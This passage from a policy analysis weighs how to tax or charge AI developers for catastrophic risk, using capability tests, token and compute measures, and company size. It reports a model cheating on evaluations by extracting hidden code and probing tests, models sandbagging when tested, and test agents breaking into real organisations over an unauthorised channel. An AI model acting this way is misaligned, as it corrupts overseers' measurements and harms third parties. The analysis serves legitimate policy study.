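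A harder question is whether the state should test a model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both the finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). Ordinary customers use the finished model, but a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, as could anyone who downloaded an open-weight model.

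Let s be the chance that attackers get the model without its safeguards, H₀ the expected harm if they do and H₁ the expected harm if they don't. Then

expected harm = s × H₀ + (1 − s) × H₁

If H₀ is $16 billion, H₁ is $2 billion and s is 10%, the expected harm is $3.4 billion. Better security that reduced s to 2% would lower it to about $2.3 billion, but neither test result would change. A charge based on the unprotected model would stay at $16 billion whatever the developer spent on security or safeguards. A charge based on the finished model would fall with better safeguards but not with better security. To reward both, the state would have to assess security separately and adjust the rate, for instance with a risk multiplier.

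High scores do not always mean that a model is much help in practice, either. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. They ran a randomised trial, which they describe as the largest public one of its kind, to test whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. Of the participants who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who could not.

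So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But it suggests that the models were not turning novices into competent virologists, though someone who saw only the test scores might have feared they were. A charge based on those scores could have been much too high.

The result applies to models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might gain more from the same model. Trials like this measure the danger much more directly than a written test does, but they are slow. This one appeared in February 2026, after developers had released more capable models. A state that waited for such evidence would levy the charge after the public had been using the models for months.

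Tests also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews how insurers have priced rare disasters and finds that they did fairly well with known dangers such as nuclear accidents. Disasters they had not considered, including the terrorist attacks of September 2001, caused ruinous losses. A charge on evaluated capabilities would likewise not cover any ability that nobody tests.

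### One model, three time horizons

Heim and Koessler consider capability much harder to measure than compute. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates the difficulty.

METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, it slipped code into its unfinished work to find out about the hidden tests it had to pass.

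Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts. The table compares the three options under three invented charges: $100 million per hour of time horizon, $500 million for each doubling above one hour, and a two-tier charge of $1 billion from 8 hours and $15 billion from 100 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Charge per hour | Charge per doubling | Tiers |
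|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $1 billion |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $7.1 billion | $3.1 billion | $1 billion |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Over $27 billion | Over $4 billion | $15 billion |

The hourly charge varies about 24-fold and the charge per doubling only 2.3-fold, so a state could make its revenue much steadier by charging per doubling. But nobody knows whether danger grows with hours or with doublings, so the state couldn't tell whether it was charging the right amount.

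METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring how much work a model can do without cheating, but under a catastrophe charge, a model that cheated more would score lower and its developer would owe less. Cheating by extracting hidden code also takes some of the same skill as hacking, and the state would want to charge for that skill.

How cheating is scored also affects the ranking of developers. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the cheating counted as success, OpenAI might owe far more for Sol than Anthropic would for either model.

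METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test results that OpenAI shared. Experts could therefore place the model below a threshold even though they could not give it a reliable score.

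This is a good argument for tiers, but only for models well away from a boundary. With an interval of 5 to 40 hours, nobody could say whether Sol belonged above or below an 8-hour line. Small errors near a boundary would be worth a lot of money, so developers would have good reason to go to court over them.

### The same model with different settings

A model's score can depend on the details of the test even when its developer does not cheat. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. It does not measure a dangerous ability, but its results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

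ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for Astra, 62.7% with a standard harness that works the same way for every developer's models and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping track of earlier reasoning. A charge of $100 million per percentage point would be about $6.3 billion on the first score and about $10 billion on the second.

The charge would also depend on how much reasoning testers allow. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting and 17.5% at the low setting. The lower score would reduce the charge to under $2 billion. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", so less reasoning does not always mean a lower score.

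OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommended that evaluators use these settings because they match how its own products work.

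OpenAI was arguing for the test that made its model look better. If it had owed money for every point its model scored, it would have had a reason not to disclose the problem. Developers will still want high scores for abilities that attract customers, such as programming, and this may partly offset the incentive to score low. The offset is weaker for the ability to help people make weapons, which few developers would want to advertise.

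The different setups can also mislead outsiders. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, and The Next Web admits that its earlier coverage left this out. A tax authority that made the same mistake could overcharge one developer by billions of dollars relative to another.

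The state could solve part of this problem by basing the charge on a model's highest score from any approved setup. An attacker will look for the settings that work best, so the highest score is a better measure of the danger than an average. It would slightly overstate what the model can do, because the highest score is likely to be one that luck has raised, but repeated runs would limit that effect.

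The extra testing need not cost much. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning, and all twelve combinations together cost about $360,000, a tiny fraction of a charge of several billion dollars. Laboratory trials with human participants would cost far more than puzzle games, however.

### Testing by a public body

Governments can do some of the testing themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network on which a successful attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

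In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The state could score this as 30% by counting completed attacks or 69% by counting completed steps. Completed attacks are closer to actual harm, but counting steps gives a more precise measure from the same number of attempts and would show a model improving before it could finish the whole attack.

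A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also succeeded on a second simulated network that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without the release of a new model. A charge calculated once, at release, would soon be out of date, so the state would have to retest models after major updates.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise bill. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that luck alone could explain the difference, though the newer version's success on the second network suggests that it really was better. The state would need to run many more attempts and fix the number of tokens a model may use, since performance might improve with a larger allowance.

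AISI warns against reading too much into the results. They show that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but the simulation differs from real systems in important ways. Still, AISI has shown that a public body can design a realistic test and run it on models from more than one developer, which a state would need to do before it could base a charge on the results.

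### How a charge would change testing

So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves which tier their models belong in. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic has designated models as CB-1, one of its own levels for chemical and biological weapons. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, although it said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

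Neither company owed the state money as a result of its decision. If the charge were $1 billion for the lower level and $15 billion for the higher one, OpenAI's decision would have cost it $14 billion and Anthropic's would have saved it as much. Both decisions may well have been right, but each required judgement, and a company that stood to lose $14 billion would find it hard to judge impartially.

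Koessler and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever decisions depend on risk estimates. These estimates are so uncertain that a company can reach a convenient answer and still make it look plausible. A charge would give developers a reason to test less, choose easier tests, train models to fail particular tasks and report the lowest result they could defend. Faivre and Cen raise much the same worry about tax discounts for good benchmark results.

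AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and perform below their ability. A developer that would benefit from a low score has less reason to check whether this has happened.

The incentive to avoid testing depends on what the state charges for an untested model. Suppose a developer thinks that a thorough evaluation is equally likely to put its model in the High or Critical tier. If it runs the evaluation, it expects to owe $8 billion on average. If the state treats untested models as High, the developer can skip the evaluation and owe $1 billion, for an expected saving of $7 billion.

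The loss of safety information may do more damage than the lost revenue. Tests help developers and governments identify dangers, which is valuable with or without a charge. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which its models had misbehaved inside the company, and METR found this openness reassuring. If such disclosures could increase a developer's charge, developers would probably disclose less.

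### Keeping the results honest

The most obvious remedy is independent testing, but METR's account of its work on Sol shows that current arrangements fall far short of what a tax would need. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

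To levy a charge on evaluated capabilities, the law would have to give evaluators access to the model and require them to report the results to the tax authority, whether or not the developer agreed with them. The state should also choose the evaluators, because developers would give the most work to those known for giving low scores.

Private nuclear insurance is a more encouraging precedent than the government's flat indemnity fee. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and sets each premium using an engineering rating from those inspections, so owners can pay less by running their plants more safely. But a government evaluator, unlike an insurer, does not lose money if it underestimates a risk. Nuclear engineering is also much better understood than AI, and Trout expects both insurers and government agencies to struggle to price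 the risk of individual AI companies, since most of the expertise is in the AI industry.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing each estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the initial idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the pathogen, and others how much it helps with growing, preparing and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total, which is found by multiplying the five estimates together. If one assessor's estimate were 20% too low, the total would also be 20% too low. But if all five were 20% too low, the total would be 67% too low, so dividing the work doesn't help much against a bias that all the assessors share.

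The state can encourage developers to have their models tested by charging the top rate for untested ones. In the earlier example, the developer would then owe $15 billion without an evaluation and expect to owe $8 billion with one. To protect universities and small companies, whose models are very unlikely to be Critical, the state could apply the rule only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

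This rule would not stop a developer from choosing an easy test. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The state would have to specify the tests and a minimum level of effort. It could also charge more when results are uncertain, by using the upper end of the confidence interval, much as Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for thresholds. For Sol, with cheating counted as failure, this would raise the charge at the hourly rate from $1.1 billion (11.3 hours) to $4 billion (40 hours). OpenAI would then have a reason to pay for more tests, since a narrower interval would probably reduce the charge.

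The state could also correct a bill later. Faivre and Cen point out that tax authorities already have auditors and records to check what companies report against. Those auditors are used to accounts rather than AI models. But a model's weights stay the same unless somebody changes them, so if the law required developers to keep a copy of every version they released, evaluators could test those versions again years later with better methods.

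Better methods will sometimes reveal dangers that an honest developer could not have found, so the state should separate corrections from penalties. A developer that tested properly might owe the difference, while one that hid results would owe a penalty too. For the penalty to deter a developer that cares only about money, the total it pays when caught has to be at least

amount hidden / chance of being caught

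A developer that reports a Critical model as High avoids $14 billion in charges. If audits catch one case in five, it would have to pay $70 billion when caught to cancel the expected gain from misreporting. Many developers could not pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return in the tax system itself. If audits caught four cases in five, $17.5 billion would be enough.

A correction also comes too late if the model causes a catastrophe first. The state could instead collect the top rate before release and refund any excess once independent evaluators had finished. The developer would then want a thorough evaluation to begin as soon as possible, and the state would not have to recover billions of dollars from a company that might no longer have the money.

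## What does a charge on deployment or company size capture, and what does it miss?

A capability test shows what a model can do, but not how many people use it or what they use it for. A charge on deployment would grow with use, and the state could assess it from figures that companies already keep for billing. But most of that use is harmless, and some of the most serious dangers involve no customers.

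### Why use might matter

Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying until they succeed. In AISI's simulated company network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Accidents also become more likely as a model is used more. If a model does something destructive once in every million tasks, it will probably never do so for a customer who gives it a hundred tasks, but it will do so about a thousand times a year if all its customers together give it a billion tasks a year.

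For rare disasters, the expected harm is roughly

uses × chance of harm per use × severity

Suppose people send a model 100 billion requests a year, and 10 million of these ask for help with dangerous biology. Each dangerous request has a 1-in-10-billion chance of leading to a pandemic that costs $16 trillion, and the other requests do no harm. The expected harm is then

10 million × 1/10 billion × $16 trillion = $16 billion a year

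If requests of both kinds doubled, the expected harm and a charge on use would also double, but a charge on training compute or test results would stay the same.

This reasoning assumes that every dangerous request adds a small risk of its own. The danger could instead depend on whether the model has a particular capability. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen, and that if it can, one of the first groups to ask will succeed. The expected harm is again $16 billion, but doubling the number of requests would barely increase it. A charge on use therefore suits dangers that build up over many attempts better than those that need only one determined user.

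### Four measures of use

Providers already bill for tokens, and National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* suggests this could make a token tax fairly simple to introduce. But a token, unlike a kilowatt-hour, has no standard size. Each developer decides how its models divide text, so the same page might be 500 tokens for one model and 700 for another. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks how anyone could identify one token when people can divide and rearrange data in endless ways.

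The House bill for a token tax, H.R. 10044, defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. With a definition this loose, a developer facing a fixed charge per token could pay less by making its tokens larger. If the tokens of its next model averaged six characters instead of four, the same text would take a third fewer tokens, and the charge would fall by a third. The bill largely avoids this problem because its rate applies to the value of the tokens rather than their number, which makes it a tax on revenue.

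Inference compute is easier to compare between models, because a larger model performs more operations on each token. The developer or cloud provider that runs the chips can measure it. As with training, an auditor would have to work out what each chip was doing. Developers could also reduce their inference compute with more efficient software, which would not make the model's answers less dangerous.

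The number of users is most relevant to deliberate misuse. If one person in 10 million would try to start a pandemic, about 100 of a model's billion users would, however few tokens each one needs. Providers know how many accounts they have, but an account may belong to a teenager, a company with 50,000 employees or a program that runs a thousand agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). A provider could also sell to a reseller and report one user instead of thousands.

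Revenue is a convenient base because accountants already record and audit it. But companies can reduce the revenue they attribute to AI by bundling it with other products. If office software costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller might attribute $10 of the price to the assistant, or only $2. Revenue also depends on price, so a developer that halves its price and sells twice as many tokens earns the same amount while creating twice as many opportunities for harm. Revenue is still a more reliable base than profit. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

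The four measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose a customer can get the same work done by either an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering or a 405-billion-parameter model. The token counts and prices in the table are invented, and the compute figures assume two operations per parameter per token.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Small model's charge as a share of the large model's |
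|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 billion | 1 billion | 300% |
| Inference compute | 4.8 × 10^19 operations | 8.1 × 10^20 operations | 6% |
| Users | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Revenue | $1,500 | $5,000 | 30% |

The customer and the work are the same in both cases, so if the danger is also the same, only the number of users gives the right charge. If the larger model is more dangerous because it can do other things, compute or revenue may give a more accurate one.

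The state would also have to choose between a fixed amount per token and a percentage of the price. According to the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, token prices fell about 200-fold a year for two years in a row. It lists the objection that a fixed tax would soon far exceed the price of a token, while a tax that fell with the price would stop raising much money. This is a problem for a tax meant to raise revenue, even if prices have fallen much more slowly. For a catastrophe charge, falling prices are a reason to use a fixed amount, because a lower price does not make a token less dangerous.

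### What a flat rate does to harmless use

In the example with 100 billion requests, the state could collect $16 billion by charging 16 cents per request. At 1,000 tokens per request, the charge would be $160 per million tokens. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a federal token tax of less than 50 cents per million, according to Digital Today.

The flat charge is wrong for every request because it is 16 cents whether the request is harmless or carries $1,600 of expected harm. Gordon and Patel object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful users alike, but for a catastrophe charge, the failure to distinguish harmless users from dangerous ones matters more.

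Suppose the value of requests to the people who make them is spread evenly between zero and $1. People give up any request worth less than the 16-cent charge, so they make 16% fewer requests, both harmless and dangerous. This avoids $2.56 billion of expected harm. It also prevents 16 billion harmless requests worth 8 cents each on average, a loss of $1.28 billion. The net gain is $1.28 billion, only 8% of what the state could achieve by stopping only the dangerous requests. By Diamond's formula, 16 cents is the best possible flat rate in this example.

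Even this result depends on dangerous users being as sensitive to price as everyone else. Someone who plans to start a pandemic is unlikely to be deterred by 16 cents. If no dangerous user gave up a request, the charge would prevent no harm and its only effect would be the $1.28 billion loss.

### Charging only for dangerous requests

The state could instead charge only for risky categories of use, such as questions about making toxins or spreading viruses. Some developers already use classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, to determine what a model should refuse. The same programs could identify which requests incur a charge.

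Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Dangerous requests are so rare that most of its flags are mistakes:

| | Requests | Flagged | Expected harm among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 million | 9 million | $14.4 billion |
| Harmless | 99.99 billion | 100 million | $0 |
| Total | 100 billion | 109 million | $14.4 billion |

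The right charge is $132 per flagged request, which is the average expected harm. Few people would pay $132 for an answer worth less than $1 to them, so the developer would probably refuse most flagged requests to avoid the charge. Refusing all of them would prevent 90% of the expected harm, compared with 8% under the flat rate, at a cost of about $50 million in lost harmless use.

A ban on answering dangerous questions would achieve much the same, but a charge leaves room for exceptions. A vaccine laboratory that needs an answer could pay for it, or the state could exempt researchers it has vetted. Charging for refused requests as well would make it expensive to look for ways around the model's safeguards. An attacker who needed 500 attempts would owe $66,000 instead of a few dollars. A wealthy attacker could still afford that, but the payments would leave a record that investigators could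 follow.

The calculation assumes that the classifier works equally well on people who are trying to fool it. An attacker could divide a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions or put some of them to a different company's model. The developer would also have a reason to make the classifier less sensitive, since each flag avoided would save the company up to $132. The state would therefore need to test the classifiers, which raises many of the same difficulties as testing models. It would also have to decide how much monitoring of private conversations to require.

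### What economists say about token taxes

Most proposals for token taxes aim to replace revenue that the state will lose if AI takes over paid work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper, recommends surcharges on model use at the point of sale. It claims one advantage is that governments could enforce them with the same systems they use to monitor computing power. PaperNotes' *Token Taxes* summarises a closely related proposal in which cloud companies act as intermediaries and audits first check token counts from the outside, then later examine the systems that produce them.

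In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood are sympathetic to a token tax on people who use AI for their own purposes, but not on companies that use it to make something else. They rely on a classic result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that taxes for raising revenue should generally not interfere with how companies produce things. For example, a tax on flour may lead bakers to use less suitable ingredients, so taxing bread does less damage.

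Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on computing power as a tax on capital, because computers are equipment that companies invest in. They would mostly save it for a distant future in which AI systems produce most of what the economy makes and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. Even then, their guidance is to exempt AI development. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic. The Brookings article *The future of tax policy* discloses this and adds that the company had no input into the analysis.)

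Both recommendations would be mistakes in a catastrophe charge. AI development is one of the main sources of the danger, and a company's agent with access to laboratory equipment or a bank's network may be able to do more damage than a chatbot that helps with homework. Korinek and Lockwood might not disagree, since they explicitly leave corrective taxes and existential risks out of their analysis and accept the standard view that taxing harm to others can make an economy more efficient.

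Albrecht (2026) applies the same result more forcefully in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use computing power, so a tax on it raises their cost. Albrecht adds that a token tax which exempts businesses is an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services. That seems right, and it suggests that the mildest version of the token tax would do very little to reduce catastrophic risk.

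Albrecht also considers the corrective argument for a tax. Computing may benefit people who don't pay for it, for example because one company's experience teaches others to use AI better, so the right tax could be negative (a subsidy). He doubts that anyone can measure such effects well enough to set policy, and he is just as sceptical of people who merely assert that AI will kill everyone.

Possible benefits to others should lower the rate. If a request caused 16 cents of expected harm and 10 cents of uncaptured benefit to others, the right charge would be 6 cents. But the benefits probably come from a wide range of uses, while catastrophic harm comes from very few. That is more a reason to charge only the dangerous uses than a reason to have no charge.

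In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes catastrophic risk seriously but opposes a charge on use. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who proposed a small tax on each API call (a request from a program to a model run on another computer) to discourage people from running endless loops in which a model keeps calling itself. These loops remove the pauses that occur when a person reads each answer before asking the next question, during which the model can do nothing and the person can decide to stop.

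Mowshowitz replies that people would put more into each call, or train the most powerful model possible so that each call was worth the tax. A tax on tokens would prevent people from avoiding the tax with larger calls, but not from training more powerful models. Suppose a small model costs $1 per million tokens and a large one costs $20. A charge of $5 per million tokens raises these prices to $6 and $25, so the large model costs about 4 times as much as the small one instead of 20 times as much. Customers would have more reason to choose the large model. A charge on inference compute would avoid this because it would be higher for each of the large model's tokens.

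Mowshowitz would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises steeply with their size, because he thinks most of the danger comes from training and very little from each additional use. He was writing when GPT-4 was the leading model. Since then, developers have learned to make models more capable by giving them more inference compute, which makes the distinction between dangerous training and safe use less clear. His point about enforcement has held up better. Any charge has to take effect before a model escapes human control, because no tax collector could stop the model afterward.

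### Dangers without customers

Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens or API calls mostly misses the training and development that produce the models. It might also lead companies to build their own models, since they would owe no tax for using those. Faivre and Cen think this is unlikely if the tax is low and AI is only a tool for the company, because building a model is expensive. Building one to avoid the tax is much more plausible for the largest companies if the charge is billions of dollars.

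Two series of incidents in 2026 show how much harm AI can do before it is sold. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

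At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one model, Mythos 5, had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. One of the other models was for internal use only.

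None of these breaches came from selling a model to a customer, so a charge on sales would have been zero in every case. Extending the charge to tokens that developers use in tests would hardly have helped. If each of the 1,200 OpenAI agents had used 50 million tokens, the total would have been 60 billion. At Cuban's maximum rate of 50 cents per million tokens, OpenAI would have owed $30,000. A much higher rate would discourage testing, which the state needs to learn how dangerous a model is. A rule on how developers must isolate their tests would address the problem more directly.

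Ordinary internal use is a larger gap. Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents working internally. If each produced 10 million tokens a day, an invented figure, they would produce about 110 trillion a year without the company selling any. A developer might use them to write its software, monitor its security or help design the next model, and a failure in any of these could be more serious than a failure in a customer's chatbot.

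Internal use has no price, so a charge on it would have to count something physical, such as tokens or operations. Faivre and Cen reach a similar conclusion about a tax on computing power bought from data centres. Such a tax would cover both training and use, but companies with their own data centres would escape it unless it also applied to internal use at a fixed rate per unit. The records of a developer's internal use would be its own logs, which nobody outside the company has a commercial reason to check.

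The charge would also miss stolen models, because thieves do not report usage. A developer that sells little but stores a dangerous model on a badly protected server would owe almost nothing. If someone stole the model, the developer's charge might even fall as customers left.

The state could charge cloud companies that run open-weight models for others, but not people who run them on their own machines. Cuban's proposal would exempt open-source models and personal devices to avoid holding back innovation. In a catastrophe charge, this exemption would steer people towards the models hardest to supervise. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and block accounts, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually cannot. The developer could pay for expected use at publication, but nobody would know how much use to expect, and the danger would depend mostly on what the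 model could do for its most harmful users.

### Which base can move abroad

A developer can move its training abroad more easily than it can move its customers. It can rent chips in another country, train a model there and sell it at home. Albrecht expects an American compute tax to push training to Canada or the Gulf states, and Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, also predicts that investment would go abroad. Neither estimates how much would leave. That amount would depend on the tax rate, since a developer that would owe $100 million on a training run will move it only if moving costs less than that.

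Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to relocate, which is a reason to tax it. How well such a tax works depends on who owes it. The AI Daily Brief describes a tax on domestic providers as a subsidy for foreign ones, because American companies could send their requests to a provider outside the United States. The state would avoid this by taxing all use by domestic customers, including their use of foreign services. Other countries already collect consumption taxes on foreign digital services from the sellers.

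The table compares three versions of the charge.

| What happens | Charge on training in the country | Charge on sales by domestic providers | Charge on use by domestic customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic developer trains abroad and sells at home | Avoided | Due | Due |
| A domestic customer switches to a foreign provider | Avoided | Avoided | Due if the provider registers |
| A domestic developer trains at home and sells abroad | Due | Due | Avoided |
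| A foreign attacker uses a foreign model | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

A charge on domestic use is the hardest to avoid by moving, but it misses the harm from use abroad. Suppose a developer makes 30% of its sales in the country that levies the charge. If the rate equals the expected harm per token, the developer pays for only 30% of the harm it is expected to cause worldwide. A pandemic that begins with a customer abroad can still reach the country. Other countries could tax the other 70%, which makes this division fair for many taxes, but most of them may charge nothing. An attacker could also pretend to be abroad, or go there.

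The state could instead require any developer that wanted to sell a model in the country to first pay the charge on its training, wherever that training took place. This would miss developers that did not need the market, including those that planned to use a model only internally, but in a large economy the charge would still cover most of the leading companies.

### Large developers as the target

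The state could look at the company as a whole rather than track every operation or sale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying safety rules to companies that do a lot of AI development, whatever models they produce. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that the United States has five to ten companies at the frontier.

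They argue in part that companies change more slowly than models. A threshold set in training operations may be outdated within a year, but a legislature can probably still recognise the leading developers. A high spending threshold would also spare small companies and concentrate the government's few experts where it needs them most.

The more important argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might join a developer's staff and sabotage its security, or a rival state might steal a method for training powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One can carry out long tasks but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they might be. A charge on each model would miss this, and so would a charge on sales.

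A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be obvious in such a small industry, and the law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one. They are more concerned that the threshold would miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities became widespread. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but they think the leading developers would still need special rules.

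Some existing laws use size to decide which developers have extra duties. California's frontier AI law reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed its compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. Illinois also uses a $500 million revenue test. In the European Union, the Commission can treat a model as a systemic risk even below the compute threshold, and the model's reach is one factor it considers. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

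These tests also have gaps. A start-up that raised $5 billion and trained a powerful model before selling anything would have no revenue or users, so tests based on either would miss it, though it would probably exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. The European test counts business customers regardless of their size, so a model used by 10,000 small bakeries would meet it, while one used only by ten large banks would not.

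### Coverage and amount

As with training compute, a measure that is good enough to decide which companies are covered may be too crude to set how much each one owes. A charge proportional to size is right only if the danger a company poses grows in proportion to its size.

Revenue fails this test. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, but one earns $4 billion a year from AI alone and the other earns $400 billion, mostly from advertising. If the base were total revenue, as in California's test, the second company would owe 100 times as much. Counting only AI revenue would bring back the problem of products that combine AI with something else.

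Research spending is more closely tied to the danger, but charging it could penalise safety work. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research and the state sets the rate at 77.5% to collect $15.5 billion. If the developer added the $2 billion safety programme from the earlier example and it counted as research, the charge would rise by $1.55 billion, whereas a charge on expected external harm would fall by $7.75 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers any activity intended to develop or train advanced models, so it might well include teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. Counting safety work hardly matters if research spending is used only as a threshold, because a company that already spends $20 billion is far above it.

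A law can use one measure to decide which companies are covered and another to set the amount they owe, as the Sanders bill does with AI receipts and company stock. A catastrophe charge could likewise use revenue or research spending to decide who must file a return, and a measure more closely tied to the danger to calculate what they owe.

A larger company could also pay for more of the harm itself, which is a reason against a charge that grows with size. In the original example, the developer was worth $500 billion, so liability left $15.5 billion of expected harm uncovered. With the same model and the same risk, a company worth $2 trillion would leave $14 billion uncovered, and one worth $5 billion would leave almost the full $16 billion. If the models were equally dangerous, the smallest company should therefore pay the highest charge, even though it would be the least able to pay it.

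## Can the bases be combined, and who would then pay what?

A company's size can determine who has to file a return, but the state still has to calculate what each company owes. Each of the three bases misses dangers that another would cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against thresholds that use training compute alone, partly because compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. Four proposals for AI combine several measures in different ways, and American deposit insurance has done something similar with banks since 1993.

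### A survey that sets the fee

Trout's fee for each large training run would be the estimated probability of various disasters multiplied by the damage they would do. A government agency would estimate the damage, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate the probability for a run with a given amount of effective compute. Suppose the experts put the chance of a $16 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000 for a run of 10^26 effective operations and at 1 in 2,000 for a run of 10^27. The fees would be $160 million and $8 billion. This improves on a flat rate per operation because the fee can rise as steeply as the experts think the danger does.

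Developers know most about their own models, so Trout wants them to take part in the survey, but they also have the strongest reason to understate the risk. Nobody can check their answers against the truth, because the disasters have never happened. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of paying for honest answers that Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted:

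score = log(actual share / predicted share)

Experts do best by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the survey asks whether a run of a certain size has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The experts know that either 60% or 20% of them have seen worrying evidence, and at first they consider these equally likely. An expert who has seen such evidence puts the chance of the 60% case at three in four, and so predicts that 50% of experts will answer yes, while an expert who has seen none predicts 33%.

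The table shows what each answer earns if everyone else is honest. It uses natural logarithms and a geometric average of the predictions.

| Answer | Score if 60% have seen evidence | Score if 20% have seen evidence | Expected score for an expert who has seen some | Expected score for an expert who has seen none |
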